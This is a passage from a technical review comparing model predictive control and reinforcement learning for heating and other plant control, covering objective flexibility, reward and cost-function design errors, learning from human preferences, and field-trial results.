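The judgement by Reiter and colleagues that MPC can adapt to new requirements while RL needs retraining is roughly right for a weight or a limit, but less so for a new kind of objective:

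| Change in the example house | Rules | MPC | Standard RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort weight doubles | Recalculate the preheat and its start time | Edit one number | Change the reward and retrain |
| Upper limit falls to 20.5 °C | Adjust the thresholds and the preheat | Edit one number | Retrain, or enforce the limit outside the policy |
| Expensive period starts at 18:00 | Move the schedule by an hour | Edit the tariff | Nothing, if the policy observes prices and trained on varied tariffs; otherwise retrain |
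| New charge for each heat-pump start | Write logic to limit starts | Add on-off variables and a cost, and perhaps find a faster solver | Add the charge to the reward and retrain |

An MPC controller applies an edited weight in its next cycle, which comes within an hour in the example house. In the Indiana field trial, only the MPC controller let people reset its comfort weight during operation. The new weight may still be a poor choice, so someone should run the optimization for a few typical days with it before applying it.

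Retraining can take so much computing that even researchers avoid it. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) examined how its HVAC policies depended on the weight between energy and comfort. Training a policy for every weight would have taken too much computing, so the study trained with an energy weight of 0.1 and recalculated the rewards afterwards with other weights. This shows how the existing behaviour would score under different priorities, but not what a policy trained for those priorities would do.

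### Policies that take weights as inputs

A weight-conditioned policy avoids much of this retraining by taking the objective weights as inputs, along with the temperatures and prices. During training, the software typically draws new weights at random for each run. The critic estimates a separate value for each objective, and the algorithm combines these values using the current weights. After installation, an operator can change the priorities by entering new weights.

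*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to simulated energy storage, where the objectives are to save money and prolong the system's life. Operators could favour savings when prices peak and longevity when the equipment is under stress, without retraining.

RL policies that take the objectives' weights as an input are an exception to the rule that RL policies need retraining when objectives change, but they may not respond properly to the weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained such policies on three games and ran them with 30 different sets of weights. For each objective, they measured the rank correlation between its weight and the result. A value of 1 means that more weight always brought a better result, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

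| Game | Correlations for the three objectives |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| A multiplayer battle game | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |

All three weights worked in Tetris, but one had almost no effect in the battle game and one worked backwards in Snake. If a comfort weight in a building controller worked backwards, an operator who raised it would get less comfort. Standard measures of multi-objective performance did not detect these problems, and sometimes gave better scores to policies that couldn't observe the weights. Ordinary PPO also tended to find better individual solutions, so the flexibility can reduce performance somewhat. Games are very different from heating, but an engineer could run the same test on a heating policy in a simulator before relying on its weights.

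Such a policy can't accommodate every change. If it was trained without noise as an objective, no choice of weights will make the heat pump quieter. *Geometric Pareto Control* (2026) notes that new priorities may still require fine-tuning or new training data. In *BEAVER* (2025), a set of simulated buildings for testing multi-objective RL, existing methods reached reasonable compromises but did worse under some changes in climate or building behaviour.

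### Successor features

Another approach is to store the consequences of actions separately from their prices. For the choice at 16:00 between preheating by one degree and holding the temperature, the Q-table contained only the totals, −$0.53 and −$0.67. Successor features keep the parts:

| Action | Cheap electricity (kWh) | Expensive electricity (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
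| Preheat | 3.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |

The controller calculates an action's value by multiplying each part by its current price and adding the results. It therefore switches to holding without any training if the expensive rate falls from $0.30 to $0.20.

In general, the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. For each policy π, the algorithm learns the expected discounted total of every feature, ψ(s, a), and the value under any weights is then

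Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

A controller can store several policies, calculate the value of each action under every policy, and choose the action with the highest value. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes the guarantee that this combined policy does at least as well as any stored policy for the new reward weights. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proved the underlying theorem, which gives a weaker guarantee when the estimated values contain errors.

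The combined policy is not necessarily the best one for the new weights. For example, the table for the house assumes particular controller behaviour after 16:00, and new prices might make other behaviour better. The features are also fixed in advance, and the building must keep responding as it did in training. Within those limits, successor features give a learned controller some of the flexibility of MPC and let an engineer see which consequence made one action more attractive than another.

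### Misdesigned rewards

A controller that can pursue almost any objective can also pursue a mistaken one. Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would prefer the car to stay parked, but of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

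A reward can score a crash below staying parked and still favour dangerous driving. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for a completed trip, with proportionally fewer for a partial one, and deducts 100 for a crash. Crashing halfway scores −50, which is worse than the 0 for staying parked. But if a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, driving scores 100p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is above zero whenever more than one trip in three succeeds. Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine rewards. Under even the strictest, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

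These flaws probably survived because designers usually adjust a reward until the trained policy looks acceptable. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and amount of training used during tuning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also says that designers commonly resort to trial and error, and proposes using human feedback to correct the reward where it is too high.

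Keeping an example house at 20 °C takes 40 kWh of electricity a day, which costs $5.00. With the heating off, the house eventually cools to 0 °C and then accumulates 480 degree-hours below that target each day. If the reward deducts the electricity cost and one cent per degree-hour, the daily penalty for leaving the heating off is only $4.80, so the best policy never turns it on. A quick calculation can reveal this mistake before training starts.

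Power grid control has a similar problem. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that if most rewards are negative, a policy may learn to crash the grid early, because ending the run stops the losses. If every step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, running the grid forever gives a discounted total of −100. A policy that could cause an immediate blackout for a penalty of 50 would do so, because it would score better. The study made the reward mostly positive to avoid this risk, and does not describe it as something that happened on a real grid. The Darmstadt heating policy, which ignored changing electricity prices, is a milder case from real equipment, though its reward was only one of several possible causes.

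### Misdesigned cost functions in MPC

Knox and colleagues apply their tests only to RL, but they point out that a cost function is equivalent to a reward with the sign reversed. MPC can therefore contain the same mistakes, such as the low comfort weight that left the simulated house in Brussels unheated.

MPC can also exploit gaps in its model. Parisio describes battery models that omit the constraint against charging and discharging at the same time, because it makes the optimisation harder. Suppose the battery loses 10% of the energy each way and the price of electricity falls to −$0.05 per kWh, so users are paid to consume it. The optimiser can then plan to charge at 5 kW while discharging at 4.05 kW. The stored energy stays constant, the losses consume 0.95 kW, and the plan earns almost 5 cents an hour from something the battery can't do. RL can exploit the same gap in a simulator, but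 a simulator can include the missing constraint without creating a harder optimisation problem for a solver.

Before the controller runs, a bad reward is about as easy to spot as a bad cost function. Both are short formulas, and the tests with parked cars and freezing houses need neither a solver nor a trained policy. Once the controller behaves oddly, the cause is easier to trace in MPC, because an engineer can look at the plan and see the battery charging and discharging in the same hour. If the solver has found the best plan, the fault must be in the cost function, the model, the limits or the input data. An RL policy may behave badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. To tell these apart, an engineer can construct the desired behaviour by hand and calculate its return. If it scores worse than what the policy did, the reward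 is at fault.

Neither MPC nor RL reveals when designers have left out an objective. If the formula omits noise, the MPC plan and the RL return will both look excellent even if the system keeps the neighbours awake.

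## How can the preferences of operators and occupants be built in?

Few occupants can assign a numerical value to a degree-hour of discomfort, but most can say which of two days they preferred. Engineers can use these comparisons to tune an MPC controller, learn its whole cost function, or train an RL policy. Overrides, comfort votes and written instructions also provide information about preferences, but they are easier to misread.

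### Why people can rank runs but not write weights

Someone choosing a weight has to know what they want and predict how the weight will affect the plant. This prediction is hard because an MPC controller plans again at every step. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, note that the numbers in the cost function often have no immediate relation to the plant's eventual behaviour. Someone comparing two finished runs doesn't need to make this prediction.

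In *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Shi and Jones (2025) argue that direct reports of comfort are noisy, biased and inconsistent, and that people are more reliable at comparing options than at scoring them. For example, an occupant who reports "seven out of ten" in January may mean something different by the same score in March.

### A model of choices

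The usual model of such comparisons is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers run A to run B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[(J(A) − J(B)) / s])

Here J is the cost of a run to that person, and s measures how unreliable the person's choices are. The probability is one half if the two costs are equal and close to 1 if A's cost is much lower than B's.

Suppose an occupant of the example house has a comfort weight of $0.20 per degree-hour without knowing it. The controller preheats by 0.75 °C on day A and by 0.25 °C on day B. By the earlier formula, the net benefit is 12.8 cents on day A and 7.0 cents on day B, so A is better by 5.8 cents. If s is 5 cents, the occupant prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5.8/5)), or 76%.

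An engineer has to infer the weight from the occupant's choices. With a weight of $0.40, the probability of choosing A would be only 30%, so a single choice of A favours $0.20 over $0.40 by about two and a half to one. If the occupant chooses A in seven of ten such comparisons, the best-fitting weight is $0.23.

That estimate assumes s is 5 cents. If s is 10 cents, the same answers give a weight of $0.15. The engineer can't tell which is right by repeating one question, so they also need pairs of days with different savings and amounts of discomfort.

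### Tuning MPC settings from choices

*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) used an algorithm called GLISp to choose which settings a person should judge next. The algorithm starts with a few random settings. After each new run, the person says whether it was better than the best run so far, and the algorithm fits a smooth function that estimates how bad each combination of settings would be.

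GLISp requires the preferred run to have a lower estimated cost by at least a small margin, instead of using the logistic model. It allows exceptions at a penalty, so one inconsistent answer can't make the fit impossible. To pick the next settings, it minimises the estimated cost minus a bonus for being far from settings already tried. Without the bonus, the search could settle too early on mediocre settings.

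The team tested the method on two simulated systems, with 50 runs and 49 comparisons for each. The first author judged the comparisons. In the first test, the controller had to lower the concentration of a chemical in a stirred reactor, and GLISp tuned the controller's time step, horizon and weight on changes in cooling. For comparison, the team also tuned the controller automatically using a scoring formula, which took several rounds of trial and error to write. The two controllers performed similarly.

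The second system, which had five settings to tune, was a self-driving car overtaking a slower vehicle. The team tried and failed to write a scoring formula, but the comparisons still led to a controller that they judged satisfactory, without an independent check.

Fifty runs are easy to do in simulation, but each reactor run could last up to 48 simulated hours, so the same search on a real reactor could take 100 days. Some trial settings may also make a plant unstable. Zhu and colleagues suggest stopping such a run and still using it in the comparison, but instability is more worrying with real chemicals than in simulation.

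Buildings can collect comparisons from occupants during normal use. Wang and colleagues simulated a commercial building whose occupant says each evening whether today was better than yesterday. Their algorithm used these answers to tune two settings of an MPC controller. One was the lowest daytime temperature, between 20 and 26 °C, and the other was the heating price above which the controller may let the building cool to 20 °C. Over two months, compared with the standard controller, the tuned controller reduced costs by up to 18.6% for a simulated occupant who cared only about cost, and discomfort by up to 23% for one who cared only about comfort.

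Today may seem better than yesterday just because the weather changed, so the algorithm also takes the average outdoor temperature into account. For the comfort-minded occupant, a version that ignored the weather did worse than the standard controller in several of eight simulations. In buildings that respond slowly, an occupant may also be judging heat left over from the previous settings. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) develops a preference-based controller that allows for such delays and tests it numerically on thermal comfort.

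Each simulated occupant in the building study cared about only one thing, which made them easier to please than real occupants, most of whom care about both cost and comfort. The best settings for the occupant who cared about cost were the coldest ones allowed. The study didn't test whether daily answers can reveal how a person balances cost and comfort.

### Learning the whole cost function

Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, learned the cost function itself. They recorded 50 runs of a simulated system of three masses joined by springs, paired the runs at random, and used the logistic model to fit a cost function to the choice made in each pair. The MPC controller then minimised that function, still subject to its model and hard constraints.

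Despite the paper's title, the choices came from a formula. In the first test, the formula selected the run with the lower hidden quadratic cost. The last column compares each learned controller with one that used the hidden cost directly, which scores 1.

| Comparisons used | Choices predicted correctly in new pairs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
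| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Even random weights predicted 83% of the choices, presumably because many pairs were easy to judge, but they produced a controller with an 83% higher cost. High prediction accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a learned cost function will control the plant well.

The results for small datasets also benefited from extra labelled data. For each dataset size, Krupa and colleagues trained 20 cost functions and kept the one that best predicted another 500 labelled pairs. A human judge would have to label those pairs too.

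In a second test, the formula ranked faster-settling runs higher and used smaller peak force only to break ties. After 1,000 comparisons, the median settling time was 8 steps, compared with 10 for random weights, but the average peak force had more than quadrupled because the formula put speed first. An engineer who had asked only about speed might not expect the resulting wear on the actuators.

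Random pairs waste many questions. El Hasnaouy and colleagues selected pairs whose outcome the current model found hard to predict, scoring each pair by

U = 0.5 − |P − 0.5|

The two days in the example house, with P = 0.76, would score 0.24, and an evenly balanced pair would score 0.5. But two nearly identical runs also score 0.5, and comparing them gives the model almost no information. The method therefore multiplies U by a measure of how much the two runs differ from each other and from earlier pairs.

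The method started with 20 labelled pairs, added 20 chosen this way, and produced a controller about as good as one trained on 300 pairs. The new controller scored better on the preference formula in 101 of 200 test runs. Again, no person answered the questions. At each round, the software also chose between two candidate controllers by their measured settling times, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that a human judge would have to make that comparison too. A person would therefore have to answer more than 40 questions.

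They compare only runs that begin in the same state. If one run of the example house starts at 20 °C and another at 15 °C after a holiday, nearly everyone will prefer the first, whatever the controller did. Only a simulation can repeat a starting state exactly, so a daily survey in a real building needs some correction for differences in starting state.

### Human feedback for a bioreactor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to a learned policy. People compare short recordings, a neural network learns a reward that fits their choices, and an RL algorithm trains the policy to maximise that reward. The logistic model compares recordings by their total reward.

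In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) tested this on a simulated tank in which microorganisms produce penicillin. The controller sets the flow of nutrients and must keep the concentration of microorganisms, or biomass, below 3.7 mol per litre so that the oxygen doesn't run short. The starting policy was a deliberately mediocre neural network that imitated an MPC controller.

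The preference data consisted of 2,133 comparisons between pairs of ten-minute recordings. A process expert judged the difficult pairs, and automatic rules based on the expert's earlier choices labelled the clear ones, such as when only one recording broke the biomass limit. The expert's judgment mattered most when one recording had more penicillin and the other had more biomass, which should speed up production later.

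The team trained 25 policies with each reward. The table shows the best policy for each reward, tested from 100 starting conditions for 150 steps each. The return mainly measures penicillin and includes no penalty for breaking the limit.

| Controller | Average return | Violations of the biomass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original MPC | 116.2 | 0 |
| Neural network before further training | 96.4 | 3 |
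| Trained with the preference reward | 106.8 | 0 |
| Trained with a hand-written reward | 108.9 | 0 |
| Trained with both rewards combined | 110.1 | 0 |
| Trained directly on preferences | 112.2 | 1,857 |

Human feedback clearly improved the mediocre policy, but so did the hand-written reward. The combined reward did slightly better, but only because of its best policy. Its second- and third-best policies scored lower than the corresponding ones trained with the hand-written reward alone. The measure of success also came from the hand-written reward, so it did not directly include anything else the expert valued.

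The last row of the table shows direct preference-based policy optimisation, which does not use a reward network. It adjusts the policy until its actions are closer to those in the preferred recordings than to those in the rejected ones. This policy had the highest return of the trained networks, but it exceeded the limit about 12% of the time, by an average of 0.016 mol per litre. Gerold and colleagues explain that it settled just above the limit, whereas the MPC controller settles just below it. A small error in the policy is enough to cause this when the most productive operating point is next to a limit.

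The length of the recordings also affected what the reward network learned. An expert who rejects a recording doesn't indicate which minute caused the rejection. With five-minute recordings, the network located the biomass limit more precisely, but the policies produced less. With twenty-minute recordings, the expert could see the long-term benefit of more biomass, but two of the three best policies broke the limit, 171 and 283 times. Mixing five-, ten- and twenty-minute recordings gave returns of about 108 without violations.

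Preferences in this kind of training can come from calculations instead of people. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to suggest switching actions, first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation. The preferred action is the one with better calculated voltages, so the model learns physics rather than an operator's judgement.

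### Overrides, comfort votes and imitation

An override provides feedback without extra effort, but it doesn't include the reason. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) lists several possible causes, including discomfort, an attempt to save money, conflicting schedules within a household, and automation that residents don't understand. An override may have more than one of these causes.

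Suppose an occupant turns the example house down from 20.8 to 20.3 °C at 17:00. If the room is too warm, the engineer should raise the comfort weight. If the occupant is worried about the bill, raising the weight is the wrong response, because the controller will then preheat less and buy more electricity at the expensive rate. A message explaining the preheating would help more.

When utilities adjust thermostats remotely to reduce demand, up to 30% of households override the changes, according to research cited in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025). Discomfort is a leading cause, but people also want to control their expenses, the timing of activities at home, and their surroundings. Changing the weight a controller gives to comfort will not satisfy people who object to remote control itself.

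A low number of manual overrides is also ambiguous. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) reports that its controller needed few overrides after learning from occupants' feedback. In a real building, this might mean that people are comfortable or that they have stopped trying to change the settings.

Comfort votes are more specific, with occupants typically rating how they feel on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). Researchers often replace real votes with the predicted mean vote, a formula that estimates the average vote of a large group. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) points out that nearly all RL studies of thermal comfort rely on such population-level models, simulated votes or building-level data, and proposes a separate comfort model for each occupant. Averages can be misleading even with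 real votes. If one person in an office votes +2 and another −2, the average is 0, or neutral, although neither person is comfortable.

A controller can also learn by imitating an operator, without anyone having to answer questions. The main drawback, Zhu and colleagues note, is that this approach can't improve on the expert's demonstrations. If an operator always preheats by 0.8 °C, the controller will probably keep doing so after the tariff changes.

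### Objectives written by language models

Two robotics projects from 2023, Language to Rewards and Eureka, popularized using a language model to write the objective. Language to Rewards translated descriptions of a movement into reward settings for simulated robots. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code, then revised them using a summary of how training had gone. Its rewards matched those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), but every revision required full RL training runs.

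A person still had to tell Eureka how to measure success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed this step by having language models derive the measure from a written description. Their average candidate reward failed, so they had to run the process several times to find good ones. If a model interprets the task incorrectly, the same mistake may also appear in both the reward and the measure of success.

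In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (2026), Tu, Jiang and colleagues trained policies to set generator output and voltage on two simulated power grids. Periodically during training, a language model scored the policies' decisions against operating rules written in plain language, and the software added this score to an ordinary reward for low cost and few violations. When a score looked doubtful, a human expert could correct it or rewrite the scoring instructions.

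On the smaller grid, with 30 nodes, the policy violated 7.4% of the limits checked when it trained without the language model, 4.3% with it, and 2.5% with the expert's corrections added. The corrected policy was also the most expensive to run, at 613 cost units compared with 555 for the policy trained with the language model alone. On a grid with 118 nodes, the language model reduced violations only from 9.6% to 9.3%, and adding the expert's corrections reduced them to 8.3%.

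Tu and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The expert seems important, though, because the language model sometimes underestimated severe violations. The software also reused each score until the next one arrived, so it could reward or punish a decision based on the score for an earlier one.

In *OccuReward* (2026), a language model revised the reward weights for a group of buildings over several rounds. By the third round, a measure of satisfaction for elderly women had risen by 567%, and the cost score was about 5% higher than under a standard rule-based controller. That controller did not account for different groups of occupants. *OccuReward* leaves a comparison with rules that account for these groups to future work, so it is unknown whether the language model would do better than a few hand-adjusted setpoints.

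Language models can also write cost functions and constraints for MPC. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a robotics paper, reports that the usual method needs examples written by experts and has no principled way to detect the language model's mistakes before the robot acts. Heating engineers have more time, so they can read the new cost function and run the optimiser with it on data from a few past days before using it.

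Letting text change a controller's forecasts is safer than letting it change the controller's objective. *LiFT-MPC* (Yi and Lestas, 2026) uses news reports to improve electricity price forecasts for a simulated storage system with real Australian prices. The controller keeps the original forecast and adds a separate correction, which combines past price patterns for events such as power-station outages and extreme weather. An engineer can inspect or remove the correction. Neither *LiFT-MPC* nor *InstructMPC*, which turns instructions into forecasts, can use a preference such as "I would rather be slightly cold than slightly warm".

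### Disagreement, rare failures and readability

Most of these methods assume a single set of preferences. Suppose two people share the example house, one with a comfort weight of $0.10 and the other with $0.40. The first would want 1 °C of preheating and the second 0.4 °C. If both answer the question about days A and B equally often, they choose A 60% of the time overall, and the logistic model fits a weight of about $0.28. The controller then preheats by 0.57 °C, which neither of them wants. The model treats their disagreement as random error, and if one person answers more often, the fitted weight moves towards theirs.

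People also can't express preferences about events they never see. If a dangerous failure occurs on one day in a thousand, 50 one-day runs have only about a 5% chance of including it. The penicillin study had a milder version of this problem. With twenty-minute recordings, the reward network gave high rewards to some states with almost no penicillin, probably because few recordings covered those states.

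Engineers should therefore write known limits as hard constraints and use preferences only to choose among plans that satisfy them. Learned MPC objectives allow this, as in the system of masses and springs. But Krupa and colleagues warn that a controller with an arbitrary learned objective is not guaranteed to be stable.

The methods also differ in how easily an engineer can interpret the result. Tuning an MPC controller's settings produces ordinary numbers, such as a minimum temperature of 22 °C, but a learned cost function can be much harder to understand. In the test with masses and springs, the hidden cost had a separate weight for each position, speed and force. The learned costs typically included large extra terms that multiplied these quantities together, even when they ranked runs almost perfectly. An engineer could easily misjudge the priorities from those terms.

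Reward networks have no meaningful weights, but engineers can plot their outputs. Gerold and colleagues found the misplaced rewards for low penicillin by varying two of the network's six inputs in each plot and holding the other four constant. Covering every pair of inputs takes 15 plots, which is practical for one tank, but a building with hundreds of sensors would need tens of thousands.

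## What have trials on real systems shown?

In the few trials that ran MPC and RL in the same building, the two saved similar amounts of energy. Researchers have rarely set out to measure interpretability or reward flexibility on real equipment. Most of the evidence on these two qualities comes from their accounts of what they had to adjust or repair and what they found hard to understand.

Field trials are scarce. For *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025), Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues looked for every peer-reviewed field test of either method in heating and cooling. They found 104 papers, about 4% of the research on the subject, and only 14 of those tested RL.

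### The Indiana house

The most direct comparison in a home comes from the Indiana trial by Mulayim and colleagues. The trial took place in a detached 208 m² house from the 1920s, with a heat pump and much less efficient electric backup heaters. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6:00 and 20 °C for the rest of the day. In the baseline, called constant-setpoint control, the thermostat followed these preferences without a supervisory controller.

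MPC ran in February and March 2023, interleaved with baseline control. RL ran in January and February 2025. After removing days with missing data or less than 20 hours under one controller, the researchers had 23 days each for MPC and RL, and 65 for the baseline.

The trial doesn't show how a neural-network policy would have performed in this house, because the RL controller was model-based. Mulayim and colleagues found four earlier residential RL trials, all of which used model-free methods, but these lasted only 43 days in total.

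Because the controllers ran in different winters, the researchers had to correct for the weather. They fitted a line to each controller's daily electricity use,

E = b · (9.78 − Tout)

where E is in kWh, Tout is the day's average outdoor temperature in °C, and b measures how steeply electricity use rises as the weather gets colder. The value of b was 5.25 for the baseline, 4.29 for MPC and 4.14 for RL. On a day averaging 0 °C, the house would use about 51, 42 and 41 kWh respectively.

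With this method, a controller's savings include energy saved by letting the house get colder. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, which leaves only the savings from running the equipment more efficiently. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Baseline | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
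| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

RL saved slightly more than MPC by the first measure and slightly less by the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the first measure runs from 25 percentage points in RL's favour to 20 in MPC's, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial difference.

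More than half of RL's saving seems to have come from keeping the house cooler. The occupants' schedule averaged 19.5 °C, and RL kept the house more than a degree below that. The occupants could have saved much of the same energy by turning down the thermostat. Both controllers also improved on the baseline by using the backup heaters less. The heaters came on three times on one cold day under the baseline, and once under each of the two controllers on comparable days.

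The dissatisfaction figures come from a standard comfort formula, and practitioners usually accept values up to 10%. The researchers held clothing and activity constant, so the figures in this trial varied only with indoor temperature.

The occupants could also report discomfort through a survey, and did so three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, when the controller had let the house get cold. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had scheduled for that hour. Following the schedule more closely would not have prevented those two reports, because the schedule didn't fully describe what the occupants wanted.

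### Two ways of setting the comfort weight

The MPC software chose a new comfort weight every 12 hours. It simulated the house with a range of weights and picked the lowest one that kept average predicted dissatisfaction below 10%. It then multiplied this weight by 1.1 during the day and 0.2 at night. The low night weight let the controller warm the house before 6:00, while the target was still 18 °C and any extra warmth counted as a deviation.

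An engineer using this method can set a goal that occupants understand, such as fewer than one person in ten feeling uncomfortable, and the software finds the weight. The two multipliers still needed tuning by hand. Predicted dissatisfaction over the whole trial was 9.9%.

Mulayim and colleagues found this procedure impractical for their RL controller and fixed its comfort weight at $3 per degree-hour. The controller's reward was in dollars, like the MPC cost function, but its planner minimised a separate internal cost with its own weights for temperature and electricity. The reward affected the plan only by gradually adjusting those internal weights, usually once a day. Changing the comfort weight would have left that day's plan unchanged, so the software couldn't compare candidate comfort weights by simulating them.

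This controller was easier to interpret than a neural-network policy, but it lost some of MPC's flexibility because the planner did not use the objective that people could understand. The fixed weight also makes the comparison less fair, since the house might have been warmer under RL if the researchers had set the weight at $4 instead of $3.

### Parameters that the researchers could read

The RL controller's value for solar heating was obviously impossible, but errors in parameters with physical names can also be harder to spot. Before deployment, the thermal resistance to the outdoors was 2.04 °C/kW in the MPC model and 1.07 °C/kW in the RL model. The temperature of the building's heavy interior parts was 20.6 °C in the MPC model and 26.25 °C in the RL model.

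These two differences partly cancel out. With the house at 20 °C and 0 °C outside, the MPC model has 9.8 kW of heat leaking outdoors and 0.6 kW flowing in from the interior mass, while the RL model has 18.7 kW leaking out and 5.8 kW flowing in. The net losses, before counting heat from sunshine and appliances, are 9.2 and 12.9 kW, which are much closer than the leakage figures. Mulayim and colleagues considered the two sets of parameters similar enough to give them confidence in both methods, but the models give quite different estimates of how well the house is insulated.

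The training data may explain some of this. The MPC data included nights when the occupants turned the heating down, so the model could learn from the house cooling and warming again. The RL data had mostly constant temperatures, which reveal much less about how a house stores heat.

The controller's internal cost weight on the heat pump's electricity quickly fell to zero and stayed there. Taken literally, this means the planner treated that electricity as free. The weight on the backup heaters stayed high, which made sense because they are inefficient, but the researchers had no clear explanation for the zero. They suspected that learning in general had suffered because the controller didn't deliberately try informative actions. The thermostat also accepted only temperature settings, so the heat pump's power use could differ a lot from the plan.

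With a neural-network policy, they probably would not have noticed the problem, because the controller was saving energy and its performance showed no obvious sign of it. Reading the parameters let them find the problem but not its cause.

Learning during operation created another risk. If the internet connection drops a command to the thermostat, a controller that learns every night may record the command as carried out and learn the wrong effect for it, whereas a controller with a fixed model loses only that one action. The researchers recommend checking the thermostat's setting before using the data for learning.

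### Engineering effort

A common argument for RL is that it takes less work to install. In Indiana, the first MPC deployment took about 190 student-days, of which 150 went on databases, software and sensors that later projects could reuse. The other 40 were specific to the house: 20 for fitting models, 10 for tuning and 10 for maintenance. The RL controller took about 45 student-days, but it used the existing infrastructure, and much of the work went into redesigning an earlier, unworkable algorithm.

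These totals are difficult to compare, so Mulayim and colleagues estimated what each controller would need in a new house with historical data already available:

| Task | MPC (engineer-days) | RL (engineer-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and thermostat connection | 4 | 4 |
| Models, training and tuning | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 6 |

The three-day difference is an informed guess about two particular programs, and the RL estimate draws on experience with a simulated test building. The team later took only two days to reuse its MPC software for cooling the Indiana house, but the model was not accurate enough to achieve the savings reported in the heating trial.

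The estimates also leave out repairs after installation. Failures in outside software or measurement systems interrupted the RL controller five times, causing about seven days of downtime, and each took between half a day and two days to fix.

Neither controller would make financial sense for most homes at this price. One engineer-day in the United States can cost more than $1,000, which the researchers equate with several years of energy savings in a typical house. Hardware can cost less than labor, as in a commercial MPC project cited by Khabbazi and colleagues, where the control hardware cost $975. Only 13 of the 104 papers they reviewed reported deployment and running costs or discussed related difficulties, so there is little basis for claiming that RL is generally cheaper to install.

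### Commercial buildings

Wang and Dong (2024), in *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems*, tested three controllers for more than five months in a real building used for research. Predictive control that learned its models from data and optimised during operation saved more than 50% of the energy the baseline used. Soft actor-critic, a model-free RL method, saved 48%. Differentiable predictive control, which uses a model to train a policy beforehand, saved 30.6%.

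The first controller took minutes to decide, while the other two took milliseconds. It also performed worse when its room-level and system-level parts lacked information from each other. Most failures, however, came from communication problems between the software and the building, as in Indiana, and making the control algorithm easier to read would do little to prevent them.

Savings of around 50% are far above the average in other trials, and one possible reason is a weak baseline. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* compared conventional rules, Guideline 36 rules and an RL controller in the same test building. Guideline 36 used 45% less energy than the conventional rules, and RL used 66% less, so rules that engineers can read achieved about two-thirds of RL's reduction. Measured against Guideline 36, RL saved about 38% in the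 field test and 21% in a simulation of a whole year.

Another trial suggests that model-free RL can still require modelling work. Silvestri describes a soft actor-critic controller that ran a real building's heating and cooling system, which stores heat in the building's structure. The controller first trained on a simple resistance-capacitance model fitted to data from the building, much like the models engineers fit for MPC.

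### Why reported savings are often too high

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the field papers used test methods that could give unreliable results. Short tests are one problem, because a controller can use heat that the previous controller stored. Suppose the example house ends a one-day test 1 °C cooler than it started. It has released 5 kWh of stored heat, which saves 1.67 kWh of electricity, or about 4% of the 40 kWh it normally needs in a day. Over a 30-day test, the same saving is about 0.1% of the electricity needed. A concrete office building stores much more heat, so the error can be larger and last for several days.

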